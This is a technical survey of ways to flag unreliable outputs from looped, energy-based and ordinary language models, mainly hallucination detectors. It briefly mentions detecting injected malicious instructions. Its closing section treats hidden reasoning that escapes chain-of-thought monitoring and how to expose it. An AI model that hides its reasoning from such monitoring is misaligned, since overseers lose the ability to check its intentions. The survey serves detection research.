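Two layers, P, turn the text into numbers e. Four layers, R, then update a random starting state r times, and two final layers, C, convert the last state into probabilities for the next token. With 32 repetitions, the computation passes through 132 layers, although the model has only eight distinct ones. R receives e at every repetition because otherwise, if the state converged to the same value from any start, it would carry no information about the text.

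An energy-based transformer learns a function E(x, y) that is low when a prediction y fits the context x. It starts from a random prediction and lowers the energy by gradient steps:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − α∇E(x, yₜ),

where α is the step size and the gradient is with respect to y. In the text version that Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) describe in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, y is a probability distribution over the next token. This resembles the optimization of a VAE's ELBO for one input, except that the objective is itself a trained network.

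### What to measure as the state settles

These designs offer four candidate warning signals:

- Remaining change, or residual: ‖f(x, z) − z‖, the distance that one more step would move the state.
- Steps to settle: the number of steps before the change falls below a threshold.
- Dependence on the starting point: how much the final states differ when the same input starts from different states.
- Final energy: the value of E at the last prediction, in models that have an energy.

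The residual has the clearest theory. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, consider a region around a fixed point where each application of f shrinks the distance between any two states to at most a fraction L of what it was, with L below 1. There,

‖z − z*‖ ≤ ‖f(x, z) − z‖ / (1 − L).

In the example above, L is 1/2. At z = 4.5, the residual is 0.75 and the fixed point is 1.5 away, which equals the bound. If L were 0.99, the same residual would allow a distance of 75, so a small residual doesn't show that a slowly moving state is close to the fixed point.

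Even a tight bound covers only the error from stopping early. For the answer to be right, the fixed point must give the right answer by a wide enough margin that a nearby state gives it too.

### Starting from a different state

In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) call a network path independent if it reaches the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. To measure this, they solve each input from the usual start and again from the solution to a different input. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

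They tested networks on two tasks that need more steps as the problems grow: finding a path through a maze, and reporting, at each position in a string of bits, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Training used 9×9 mazes and 32-bit strings. The table covers 500 larger problems per task (13×13 mazes and 64-bit strings). In the attack, an optimizer searched for starting states that led the network away from its usual solution.

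| Task | Network | Path-independence score | Accuracy | Score under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Path dependent | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Mazes | Path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Bit strings | Path dependent | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Bit strings | Path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

Anil and colleagues also changed path independence directly. Starting half of the training examples from random noise raised both the path independence score and the accuracy on longer strings. Penalizing the network for reaching similar solutions from different starting points lowered both. This is good evidence that path independence helps a network as a whole.

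Anil and colleagues scored individual bit strings with their 12 best-generalizing networks. Right answers mostly had high scores and wrong answers low ones, and Anil and colleagues recommend using the score to check individual predictions without labels. They show the result as a histogram but don't give a detection rate. The histogram pools all 12 networks and strings of 16 to 256 bits, so part of the separation may only reflect that long strings are harder. The evidence would be more convincing if the score separated right from wrong answers among strings of the same length.

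The residual was a worse indicator of reliability in the same study. On many mazes the state kept cycling among a few nearby states, all of which gave the right answer. One network had an average residual of 11.83 on the familiar 9×9 mazes and 0.016 on unfamiliar 25×25 ones, while its accuracy was above 99.8% on both. The residuals probably differed because the solver had up to 40 steps for the small mazes and 400 for the large ones. A residual threshold therefore makes sense only for a fixed number of steps, much as a threshold on policy–search disagreement does for a fixed amount of search. Large residuals did accompany errors when the state diverged, but the path-independence score was low in those cases too.

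### A stable wrong answer

A network can also settle firmly on a wrong answer. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) studied the hierarchical reasoning model (HRM), a small looped network trained on variations of 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles. HRM solved 55% of the unseen puzzles in the same collection.

For one puzzle, runs from many starting points showed that HRM's state had two fixed points, one right and one wrong. From any start closer to the right one, HRM solved the puzzle in one or two steps. From a start closer to the wrong one, the state moved there and stayed for many steps, sometimes for good. At the wrong fixed point the residual is close to zero and further iteration changes nothing, so only a different starting point reveals that another answer was available.

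To explain why the wrong point is stable, Ren and Liu counted the repeated digits in each row, column and box of the grid. A row with two 5s and three 7s adds 1 + 2 = 3 to the count, and a legal grid has a count of zero. The wrong fixed point was a shallow local minimum of this count, which rose slightly along the direct path to the right answer before dropping to zero. Ren and Liu caution that the result doesn't prove that HRM minimizes this count or anything like it. The count would have exposed this mistake, but computing it requires knowing the rules of Sudoku, and most questions people ask a language model have no such test.

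The number of steps is hard to interpret as well. Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly with each step, but on a single puzzle it typically stays level for a long time and then drops to zero almost at once, or never drops. While the error is level, a puzzle that HRM is about to solve looks much like one it will never solve.

HRM had the opposite problem on puzzles much easier than those it trained on. With only one row or one cell blank, it stayed on the right answer 75% of the time and sometimes replaced a correct grid with a wrong one. Here, continued movement would have been a reasonable sign that the input was unfamiliar. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed the problem.

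Ren and Liu got past many wrong fixed points by presenting each puzzle in several equivalent forms, with the digits relabelled, and taking a majority vote among the runs that halted. This alone raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. With the extra training data and votes from ten saved versions of the network as well, accuracy reached 96.9%. Many of HRM's mistakes therefore depended on how the puzzle was presented. Disagreement between its answers to the relabelled versions should flag these mistakes, as disagreement between mirrored positions does in chess, but the experiment measured the vote's accuracy, not how well disagreement predicted errors.

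### From 2.6% to 99.8% on Sudoku

*The Given and the Found*, an essay published by the blogger lukstafi with Claude Opus 4.7 as its named author, says that iterating a learned update to equilibrium, rather than applying it once, could raise accuracy on the same puzzles from 2.6% to 99%. Both figures come from Huang and colleagues, but they belong to different networks.

| Network | Computation per puzzle | Accuracy |
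|---|---|---|
| One-pass network | 42 different blocks, once each | 2.6% |
| Looped network | 2 blocks, 21 times | 32.6% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner | 16 iterations, 1 start | 86.4% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner | 64 iterations, 1 start | 93.0% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner | 64 iterations, 128 starts | 99.8% |

The 2.6% score comes from a separate one-pass network, not from a fast answer by the network that reached 99.8%. The one-pass network had 105.6 million parameters, against about 5 million for the others, and it had largely memorized its training puzzles, on which it scored 93.8%. Each iteration of the Equilibrium Reasoner already applies its blocks 42 times in total, and the top score also needed 128 separate starts. The comparison that holds the number of block applications constant is 2.6% against 32.6%, as the essay later states. It measures the benefit of reusing layers during training, not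 an amortization gap.

Huang and colleagues found that the average residual and the average error fell together as they gave the network more iterations. That could happen even if the residual couldn't show which puzzles the network got wrong. In a more demanding test, they ran the network from many starting states on the same puzzle and kept the answer with the smallest residual. With an ordinary looped network, this did worse than a majority vote, because runs could converge on wrong answers with small residuals. It matched or beat the vote after they changed the training to use random starting states and add a little noise at every step. Training can therefore make the residual a better guide to correctness, but we can't assume it is a good guide in a network trained differently. The test also ranks answers to the same puzzle, whereas a warning system has to rank answers to different puzzles.

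Some puzzles had no fixed point that gave the right answer. Every run on such a puzzle ends up wrong, however small its residual. If the runs all reach the same fixed point, comparing runs from different starting points doesn't reveal the error either.

Disagreement between starts can also be a false alarm. Most mazes in one popular dataset have several shortest paths, so a network can return different paths from different starts and be right each time. Training on this dataset counts only one path as correct, and Huang and colleagues found that additional iterations then either didn't help or slightly lowered accuracy. More computation reliably helped only after they built a set of mazes with unique solutions.

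The network also has a small output that learns during training to predict whether the current answer is correct, and iteration stops once it predicts success. On a random sample of 2,048 puzzles, this cut the average number of iterations from 1,024 to 58.7, while accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 95.3%. So at most about 6% of the puzzles can have used all 1,024 iterations. Failure to stop could be a good warning if these puzzles overlap with the 4.7% that were answered incorrectly, but the averages can't show whether they do. Unlike the gap, this output needs labels, because it learns from the correct answers.

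### Settling in a language model

Geiping and colleagues test their recurrent-depth model on HellaSwag (everyday inference), ARC-Challenge and SciQ (science), and GSM8K (school maths problems), and give its scores after one step and after 32 steps.

| Benchmark | 1 step | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 29.3% | 65.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 24.1% | 38.2% |
| SciQ | 47.1% | 93.5% |
| GSM8K (lenient scoring) | 0% | 42.1% |

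The one-step answers are poor partly because training used 32 steps on average, which did little to improve the model's answers after one. A version trained to make a single pass scored 46.4% on the easier ARC questions. At the same point in training, the looped model scored 34.0% with one step and 53.6% with 32. Comparing the first step with the last therefore exaggerates what iteration adds. The gap would also be large on many questions that the model eventually answers correctly.

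Comparing neighbouring steps avoids this. Geiping and colleagues stopped iterating on a token when the KL divergence between two successive predictions fell below 0.0005 nat. This barely changed the score on a test of conversation quality (5.56, against 5.63 with a fixed number of steps). The model converged quickly on high school mathematics but took 3.5 more steps on average for questions about moral scenarios.

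Needing more steps wasn't necessarily a sign of unreliability. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 steps when the prompt contained no worked examples, but only after about 32 when it contained 25 to 50, because the model used the extra steps to draw on the extra information. For some tokens, such as a number in a maths problem, the state kept moving in a regular orbit. In the cases Geiping and colleagues plotted, different random starts led to the same orbits, so the residual would stay high there even though the starting point hardly mattered. They measured settling to save computation, and didn't test whether tokens that settled slowly led to wrong answers.

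### Can the final energy serve as a warning?

Gladstone and colleagues argue that energy, unlike a residual, measures how good the answer itself is. They expect a learned check to generalize better because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, a network trained to solve small mazes may fail on large ones, but the rule for recognizing a valid path is the same at any size. They also suggest that an energy function that is hard to minimize, or has many local minima, indicates uncertainty.

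Energies are hard to compare between inputs, however. Suppose two candidate answers have energies of 2 and 5 in one context, and 12 and 15 in another. Probability is proportional to e^(−E), so the model is equally confident in both contexts, with the better answer about 20 times as probable as the other. Yet a threshold of 10 on the final energy would flag only the second context. Adding a constant to every energy in a context leaves the gradient steps and the final prediction unchanged, so the update rule does not put contexts on a common scale. Subtracting the refined answer's energy from the fast answer's would cancel the constant, just as likelihood regret cancels log p(x).

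Gladstone and colleagues report that additional steps improved their model's language predictions by 29% more than they improved those of a standard transformer. The benefit was larger on data further from the training data. The gap hypothesis predicts this pattern because it expects more room for improvement on unfamiliar inputs, but the result compares whole datasets rather than individual inputs. The refined answers on unfamiliar data were also better than the first ones, so a large improvement would not by itself show that the final answer is wrong.

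The gradient steps may also find predictions that have low energy only because the learned function is wrong, just as a planner with a flawed model of a game can choose moves that look good only because of the model's errors. Gladstone and colleagues say that using one network to both generate and check answers solves this adversarial problem.

### The layers of an ordinary transformer

A standard transformer can be treated as a short refinement process too. Each layer adds a correction to the state it receives:

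hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ).

Unlike a looped network, it uses different weights at every layer, so it has no fixed point to approach, and the process ends after the last layer. As in Leela's chess network, the last state isn't always the best.

To see what a transformer would predict at an intermediate layer, researchers can apply its final output step, U, directly to hₗ, a method called the logit lens. This works poorly in early layers, which may represent the same information differently. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, first applies a small correction trained for that layer:

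pₗ = softmax(U(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)).

Training adjusts Aₗ and bₗ to bring pₗ as close as possible to the model's final prediction, so it needs no correct answers. The predictions from the first layer to the last form a trajectory. Belrose and colleagues detected prompts containing inserted malicious instructions by looking for trajectories unlike those of normal prompts. An unusual prompt can therefore produce an unusual trajectory, but an ordinary question that the model gets wrong may not.

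Kim, Yoo and Oh, in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested whether a language model's predictions develop differently across layers when its final answer is wrong. They gave multiple-choice questions to five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and used the tuned lens to read the predictions at each layer. For each question they recorded the prediction depth, the layer after which the model's top answer no longer changed. Prediction depth is the transformer's equivalent of the number of steps an iterative model takes to settle. They treated wrong answers as a sign of uncertainty, which is a rough measure because a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer.

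The probability of the final answer rose abruptly at nearly the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong. The correlation between being wrong and settling late ranged from −0.17 to 0.48 across 85 combinations of model and test. All but four were positive, but about two thirds were below 0.3. If half the answers were wrong and prediction depth were roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.3 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.67, well below the 0.919 that Llama's ordinary confidence reached on CommonsenseQA.

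Late settling is therefore a real but weak sign of error on individual questions. Kim and colleagues also found that the difference in depth between right and wrong answers grew with a model's accuracy on a test. More capable models might therefore show a clearer signal, but any one model would show the faintest signal on the subjects where it makes the most mistakes.

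## Does disagreement between fast and slower answers detect hallucination?

Tracking how a prediction settles across layers gives only a weak sign of error. Most hallucination detectors instead compare a model's outputs, either several answers to the same question or several predictions made while producing one answer, and treat disagreement as a warning. Nearly all the studies count any wrong answer as a hallucination, so their results cover arithmetic mistakes as well as invented facts.

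### Checking answers against imagined examples

In *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) came closest to comparing a fast answer with an optimized belief. They studied in-context learning tasks in which the model labels a new case. They assumed that a hidden mechanism, such as a rule for sorting news stories by topic, produced the labelled examples in the prompt. Each mechanism has a set of likely answers with a total probability of at least 1 − ε, and any answer outside that set counts as a hallucination.

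A language model doesn't reveal which mechanism it has inferred, so the method uses further examples from the model in its place:

1. Give the model the real examples and have it generate more, both cases and labels, adding each to the prompt.
2. With this longer prompt, sample K answers to the new case and record their log probabilities. The cutoff is the ε quantile of these values.
3. With the original prompt, sample K answers to the same case. Count how many have a log probability below the cutoff when the model scores them with the longer prompt.
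4. Repeat with M sets of generated examples and average the results.

The original prompt produces the fast answers, and the longer prompt produces the slower judgement of them. Doob's theorem, a result about Bayesian updating, justifies this approach. An endless series of examples generated from a Bayesian model's own predictions would identify a single mechanism, drawn at random from the posterior.

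Jesson and colleagues first tested the method on a transformer they had trained on random mathematical functions, so they knew the true mechanism. The estimated hallucination rate closely followed the true rate when the prompt had few examples, but was too low when it had many. They then gave Llama-2-7B six text-classification tasks, with 2 to 32 examples in the prompt. The estimates based on five generated examples were nearly the same as those based on real extra examples from the task.

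The estimate also followed the actual error rate on three of the tasks: judging sentiment, judging subjectivity and sorting news. This required setting ε to 0.75, which counts every label except the most probable one as a hallucination, provided the most probable label has a probability above 25%. At 0.05, a label with a probability of 10% would not count as a hallucination. On the other three tasks, which involved matching medical questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another, the estimate diverged from the error rate. Llama was close to random guessing on these tasks, so they are where a user would most need a warning.

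Even when it works, the method doesn't measure an amortization gap. Suppose the examples in a prompt fit two rules equally well, and one rule gives the answer A while the other gives B. An exact Bayesian assigns each answer 50%. Once the generated examples fit only one rule, half of the original answers conflict with it, so the estimated hallucination rate is 50%. But 50% was the right probability for each answer, and more computation could not have improved it. The method has detected an ambiguous prompt, which justifies a warning but is not an inference error. It also assumes that the model is roughly a coherent Bayesian, although Falck and colleagues found violations of the martingale property.

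Jesson and colleagues tested how well the method predicts error rates but did not report an AUROC. A method can estimate the average error rate well without separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, if a detector gives every answer a 20% chance of being wrong, and 20% are wrong, its estimate of the error rate is exact but its AUROC is 0.5. Across nine language models and ten benchmarks, *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) found almost no relation between how accurately a method estimated a benchmark's error rate and how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

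### Asking the same question again

A simpler approach is to sample several answers and check whether they agree. Its best-known form is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues applied to hallucination in *Nature* in 2024. It groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and computes the entropy of the groups. Results vary widely even between similar tasks. For Mistral-7B, *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.767 on SVAMP but only 0.525 on GSM8K, both sets of maths word problems.

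Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, dropped the grouping by meaning. They asked each question five times, extracted the final answer with a simple program and computed

U = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

where p(a) is the share of samples that gave answer a. This answer instability is 0 if all five agree, 0.50 if one differs and 0.67 if they split three to two.

The test used 130 prompts, including 50 school maths problems, 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 30 instructions with a rule to follow, such as writing a sentence without digits. The AUROC for detecting a wrong majority answer was 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.793 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.750 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.643 for GPT-4o. The last figure is very uncertain (0.514 to 0.768) because GPT-4o made few errors. By task, the AUROC was 0.963 for the instructions but only 0.680 for maths and 0.656 for multiple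 choice.

Arana and colleagues report similar scores for semantic entropy, but they grouped answers by exact match, which they acknowledge makes the two measures functionally equivalent. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether grouping by meaning would help with longer answers.

Repeated sampling is not iterative inference, because the fifth sample is no closer to an optimized belief than the first. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, five samples only roughly estimate probabilities that one pass computes exactly. Sampling can add more information when the model reasons in writing first, since each sample may reach its answer through different reasoning.

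Instability also helped decide which questions should get more computation. When the answers to a question disagreed, Arana and colleagues asked it again and instructed the model to reason step by step. This was about as accurate as repeating every question that way, and used fewer tokens.

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, continue the conversation instead of restarting it. They add follow-up questions until the exchange has 20 answers, and a small classifier scores each answer from the model's internal activations. Their SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in the series of scores:

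max |Sₖ₊₁ − 2Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁|.

Scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give a SpikeScore of 1.3, while a steady rise from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 gives 0. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average SpikeScore was more than twice as high for conversations that began with a hallucination as for those that didn't, even on subjects the classifier had not trained on. Their SpikeScores also varied more, so the difference in averages alone doesn't show how well the score separates individual answers. The classifier needs labelled answers for training.

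### Warning signs within a single answer

Two other methods need no additional answers. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities:

p(token) = e^(its logit) / Σ e^(logit),

with the sum over all tokens. Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, treat the logits as energies with the sign reversed. Under this interpretation, the logit of the token chosen at one step and the log of the sum at the next step both measure the energy of the same text. In theory the two values should match, and the difference between them is the spilled energy.

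Minut and colleagues measure the spill at the token that carries the answer. They find that it correlates with factual errors, biases and other failures. The method requires no trained classifier, and they describe its detection performance on nine benchmarks as competitive. Their definition of hallucination is very broad and explicitly includes biased outputs and failures of common sense.

Ordinary training does little to make the two energies match. As with the energies of an energy-based transformer, adding a constant to every logit leaves the prediction unchanged. But it changes the log of the sum, so the spill can grow or shrink even when the predictions stay the same. *Semantic Energy* (2025), which proposes a related detector, acknowledges that logits are not strictly energies, because the training loss does not fix their scale. They behave like energies only through indirect effects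 of the network's initialization and regularization. The score may still work in practice, but a large spill does not necessarily mean that the model has made an error of inference.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, look for instability while a model writes out its reasoning. At each token they compute

Iₜ = Dₜ + Hₜ,

where Dₜ measures how much the probabilities for the next token differ from those one step earlier, and Hₜ is the entropy of the current probabilities. The highest value of I is the score for the whole answer. On 300 GSM8K problems, its AUROC for wrong answers was 0.681 with Qwen2.5-1.5B and between 0.657 and 0.741 with Llama-3.2-1B, depending on the sampling temperature.

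Almost all of this came from the entropy. With D alone, the AUROC for Llama was about 0.52. Chen and colleagues suggest that D was nearly constant because they recorded only the 50 most probable tokens at each step, and these lists often had little overlap. Predictions for different positions in a text also usually differ even when the reasoning is sound. In a looped model, successive predictions are for the same token, so a change between them is easier to interpret.

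Accuracy also varied with when instability peaked. In 100 answers from Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 46% when the peak came in the first quarter of the text and 14% when it came in the second half. A model that changes course early has more time to recover. But only 14 answers had a late peak, and two of those were correct. Earlier peaks still went with higher accuracy when Chen and colleagues located the peak within a fixed opening stretch of each answer, so differences in length are less likely to explain the pattern.

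### Was a better answer available?

Disagreement can expose an error only if another procedure leads the model to a different answer. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined how often the right answer was among a model's probable outputs. They called a wrong answer a commitment failure if the first tokens that could begin a correct answer had a total probability of at least 0.2. Across nine instruction-tuned models, these failures made up 16% of hallucinations in the smallest models and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B.

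These figures probably overstate how often the model had the right answer available. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the first token matched a correct answer but the rest did not. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes Adam Levine, the probability of "Adam" counts towards the right answer, even if most of that probability was for Adam Levine. Cases where the first token belonged to a different answer made up only 2.9% to 10.2% of hallucinations.

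In one such case, the right answer, St Basil's Cathedral, had a total probability of 0.50, divided among first tokens such as "Saint" and "St". The model instead wrote "Mos", which had a probability of 0.31. Adding probabilities by meaning would have recovered the right answer. This would help less in large instruction-tuned models, where nearly all the probability of the right answer is already on one token. When the first token was wrong, it was on average 1.45 times as probable as all the correct ones combined in Llama-3.1-70B, and 1.65 times in Qwen2.5-72B. Since the calculation requires knowing the right answer, it can explain errors but can't detect them.

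Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models fail to use facts they can recall. Part of their benchmark, TrapQA, has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. In each question, the model reads a biography that fits both scientists, plus one fact that rules one out, and must identify the scientist described. Two separate probe questions test whether the model can recall how the decisive fact applies to each scientist.

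Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its thinking set to low, chose the wrong scientist 699 times. In 424 of these cases (61%), it answered both probes correctly. This share ranged from 36% to 80% across the models and settings in the study. Including both scientists' full profiles in the prompt almost eliminated the errors, which suggests that the models could compare the facts but didn't always retrieve them when needed.

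A detector could use such contradictions as a warning, flagging an answer whenever the two probes together point to the other scientist. This would have caught all 424 of those errors. A false alarm would require a right answer and two wrong probes. Claude gave 417 right answers with at least one probe wrong, so there could have been at most 417 false alarms, and at least half of all alarms would have flagged real errors. Hu and colleagues recommend checks of this kind but have not tested them. The main difficulty in practice would be choosing the probes, which the benchmark builds from a fact already known to be decisive.

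### When longer thinking helps and when it hurts

Hu and colleagues also asked the same questions at two levels of thinking. They published only the total errors at each level, but these totals set limits on how well disagreement could detect errors. Each question has two options, so the two answers disagree whenever longer thinking corrects an error. Claude made 699 errors at the low setting and 182 at the high setting, so at most 182 of the original errors can have remained. The two answers must therefore disagree on at least 517 of the 699, or 74%.

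| Model | Errors, low thinking | Errors, high thinking | Low-thinking errors that disagreement must catch | Share of alarms that mark a low-thinking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 699 | 182 | at least 74% | 79–100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,089 | 309 | at least 72% | 78–100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 344 | 300 | at least 13% | 53–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73 | 92 | no guaranteed minimum | 0–44% |

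For DeepSeek, the comparison is between its separate chat and reasoning modes. The results for Claude and DeepSeek are impressive, but a harder test is whether disagreement also predicts errors in the longer answer. For Claude, the published totals are not enough to tell, because the longer answer could be wrong in anywhere from 0% to 21% of disagreements, compared with 6% of all its high-thinking answers.

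The slower answer isn't always better. With longer thinking, Gemini's errors rose from 73 to 92, so at least 19 right answers became wrong. If disagreement had been used to flag its faster answers as wrong, at least 56% of the flags would have been false alarms. Gemini was also used to help write the questions, so its low error rate is hard to compare with the other models' rates, but this doesn't explain why longer thinking made it slightly less accurate.

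### Errors repeated with confidence

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time produces no disagreement. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there to be washed.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) repeated a similar walk-or-drive question 210 times under varying instructions. The model answered "walk" 194 times and "drive" 10 times, and gave no clear answer 6 times. The error rate was at least 85% under every set of instructions, with or without extended thinking, and even when the prompt mentioned that the car was in the user's driveway. At the overall error rate, five independent answers would all be wrong about 78% of the time, and answer instability in those cases would be zero.

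Repeated errors also explain why detectors did poorly on TrapQA. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.528, SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between sampled answers, had 0.580, and a classifier trained on the model's activations had 0.657. A checker that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles had 0.987. The comparison is uneven because this checker had access to the relevant evidence, but it suggests that looking up the facts is a better remedy for these errors than asking the model again.

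Chen and colleagues found that their score could do worse than chance. On ReClor, a test of logical reasoning, most of the wrong answers were stable, and the score's AUROC fell below 0.5. All of these measures detect fewer errors when the errors are less like random guesses.

Instruction tuning may make this problem worse as models grow. Yeom and colleagues examined cases where a model's first token belonged to a wrong answer even though the model gave the right one substantial probability. In these cases, the wrong token's average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in models without instruction tuning. They also note that Farquhar and colleagues treated confident errors separately from the arbitrary, changeable answers that semantic entropy targets.

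### Do the extra answers earn their cost?

A detector that needs additional answers should outperform two simpler methods. One uses the token probabilities from the first answer, which take almost no extra computation. The other samples ordinary repeated answers with the same amount of computation as the detector and measures how much they disagree. Without both comparisons, a good AUROC may only reflect information already available, or the benefit of sampling more.

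Jesson and colleagues generated 10 sets of 5 examples for each case in their language experiments. For each set, they sampled 50 answers from the longer prompt and 50 from the original one. That comes to about 1,050 generations per case, although most were short labels. A fair test would compare the result with what could be learned from 1,050 ordinary answers.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) compared several scores on the same answers in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under the model's own predictions, averaged over tokens. Their own method, fDBD, adapts a detector of unfamiliar images. It measures how far the network's last internal state is from the point where a different token would become the most probable.

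| Score | Extra answers | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | AQuA (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B: perplexity | 0 | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: semantic entropy | 3 | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: SelfCheckGPT | 3 | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: fDBD | 0 | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B: perplexity | 0 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B: semantic entropy | 3 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
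| Qwen-2.5-7B: SelfCheckGPT | 3 | 0.602 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B: fDBD | 0 | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

Perplexity, which needs no extra answers, beat semantic entropy in all six comparisons and SelfCheckGPT in three. fDBD did best in every comparison and added only about 2% to the time per token. Liu and colleagues point out that sampled answers to reasoning problems can differ because there is more than one valid way to solve them. They also report that their method's advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long.

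Perplexity may not be the strongest low-compute baseline, because it averages over every token of the written reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B's direct confidence did much better on CommonsenseQA, with an AUROC of 0.919, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because that model was larger and gave no reasoning first. A study that compares its detector only with perplexity could easily overstate how well the detector works.

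*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured how well 33 models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones on MMLU. The AUROC averaged 0.777 over eight Anthropic models and 0.573 over five Gemma models. It was 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. Five-sample instability reached an AUROC of 0.656 on the multiple-choice questions that Arana and colleagues took from MMLU. The value of extra sampling therefore probably depends on how informative a model's confidence already is.

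For reasoning models, sampling can be worth the extra computation. In *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested five such models with accessible probabilities on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. A token-based entropy score performed about as well as guessing, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.58. SINdex, which compares five sampled answers by the similarity of their meaning, reached 0.74 to 0.78. Standard semantic entropy also uses sampled answers but reached only 0.52 to 0.56, so how a detector groups answers can matter more than whether it samples them.

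Wang and colleagues' method, RACE, improved on SINdex by also comparing the reasoning given for each answer. In one example, three of four responses mentioned New York City, but their reasoning diverged and included unsupported claims. RACE summarizes each reasoning text as its essential steps and combines the disagreement among those steps with that among the answers. It also measures how well the main reasoning predicts the sampled answers and how much of the original text the summary left out. RACE reached 0.78 to 0.81 on the same five models. Comparing reasoning can help even if the written reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, because detection only requires that the text vary more when the answer is wrong.

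The five extra responses added only 41% to the running time in their test because the graphics processor generated all six together. The total computation was closer to six times that of a single response. On a system whose processors are already fully occupied, the running time would also be closer to six times as long, so studies should report both running time and total computation.

None of these studies measures an amortization gap and tests it as a hallucination detector. In an ordinary language model, researchers would first have to choose an objective to optimize for a single question. An energy-based transformer already has one, its energy, so it would be a good place to start. Researchers could record how much the energy falls between the first and refined predictions, and check whether a large fall predicts that the refined answer is wrong. To be worth using, the gap would need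 to predict errors better than both the refined answer's own probability and ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation as the refinement.

### How many alarms would be genuine

A detector's usefulness depends on how common errors are, which its AUROC doesn't reflect. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 2% of them are wrong. A detector that catches 80% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of the right answers would flag 160 wrong answers and 980 right ones, so only about 14% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

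| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Right answers | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 alarms are genuine, a precision of 14%. If 20% of the answers were wrong, the same detector would raise 1,600 genuine alarms and 800 false ones, a precision of 67%. Detectors therefore look more useful on difficult benchmarks than they would be on everyday questions that the model mostly gets right.

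This hypothetical detector is also better than most real ones. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of errors with 10% false alarms corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93. A detector with an AUROC of 0.75, closer to what answer instability achieved, would have to flag about 46% of the right answers to catch the same 160 errors. It would raise nearly 4,500 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 25 would be genuine.

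Whether this is acceptable depends on what is done with the flagged answers. In the first example, withholding them all would block 980 right answers to stop 160 wrong ones. Sending them for a slower check would be more reasonable, since only 11% of all answers would need one. But if the detector requires five extra samples per question, the system will have generated 50,000 additional answers before any of those checks begin.

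## Could the gap reveal hidden reasoning?

Hidden reasoning is computation that determines a model's answer but doesn't appear in what the model writes. Developers worry about it because they read a model's chain of thought to check for bad intentions or faulty logic. Hallucination detectors can miss it because they look for wrong answers, and hidden reasoning can lead to a right one.

Comparing fast and slow answers could expose hidden reasoning in three ways. If a model immediately gives the right answer to a problem with many dependent steps, it may have computed those steps internally, so in this case a small gap is the warning sign. If the model's answer is already fixed before the written reasoning begins, that reasoning may not have produced it. And if the answer changes after written reasoning, either answer may differ from what the model internally represents as true.

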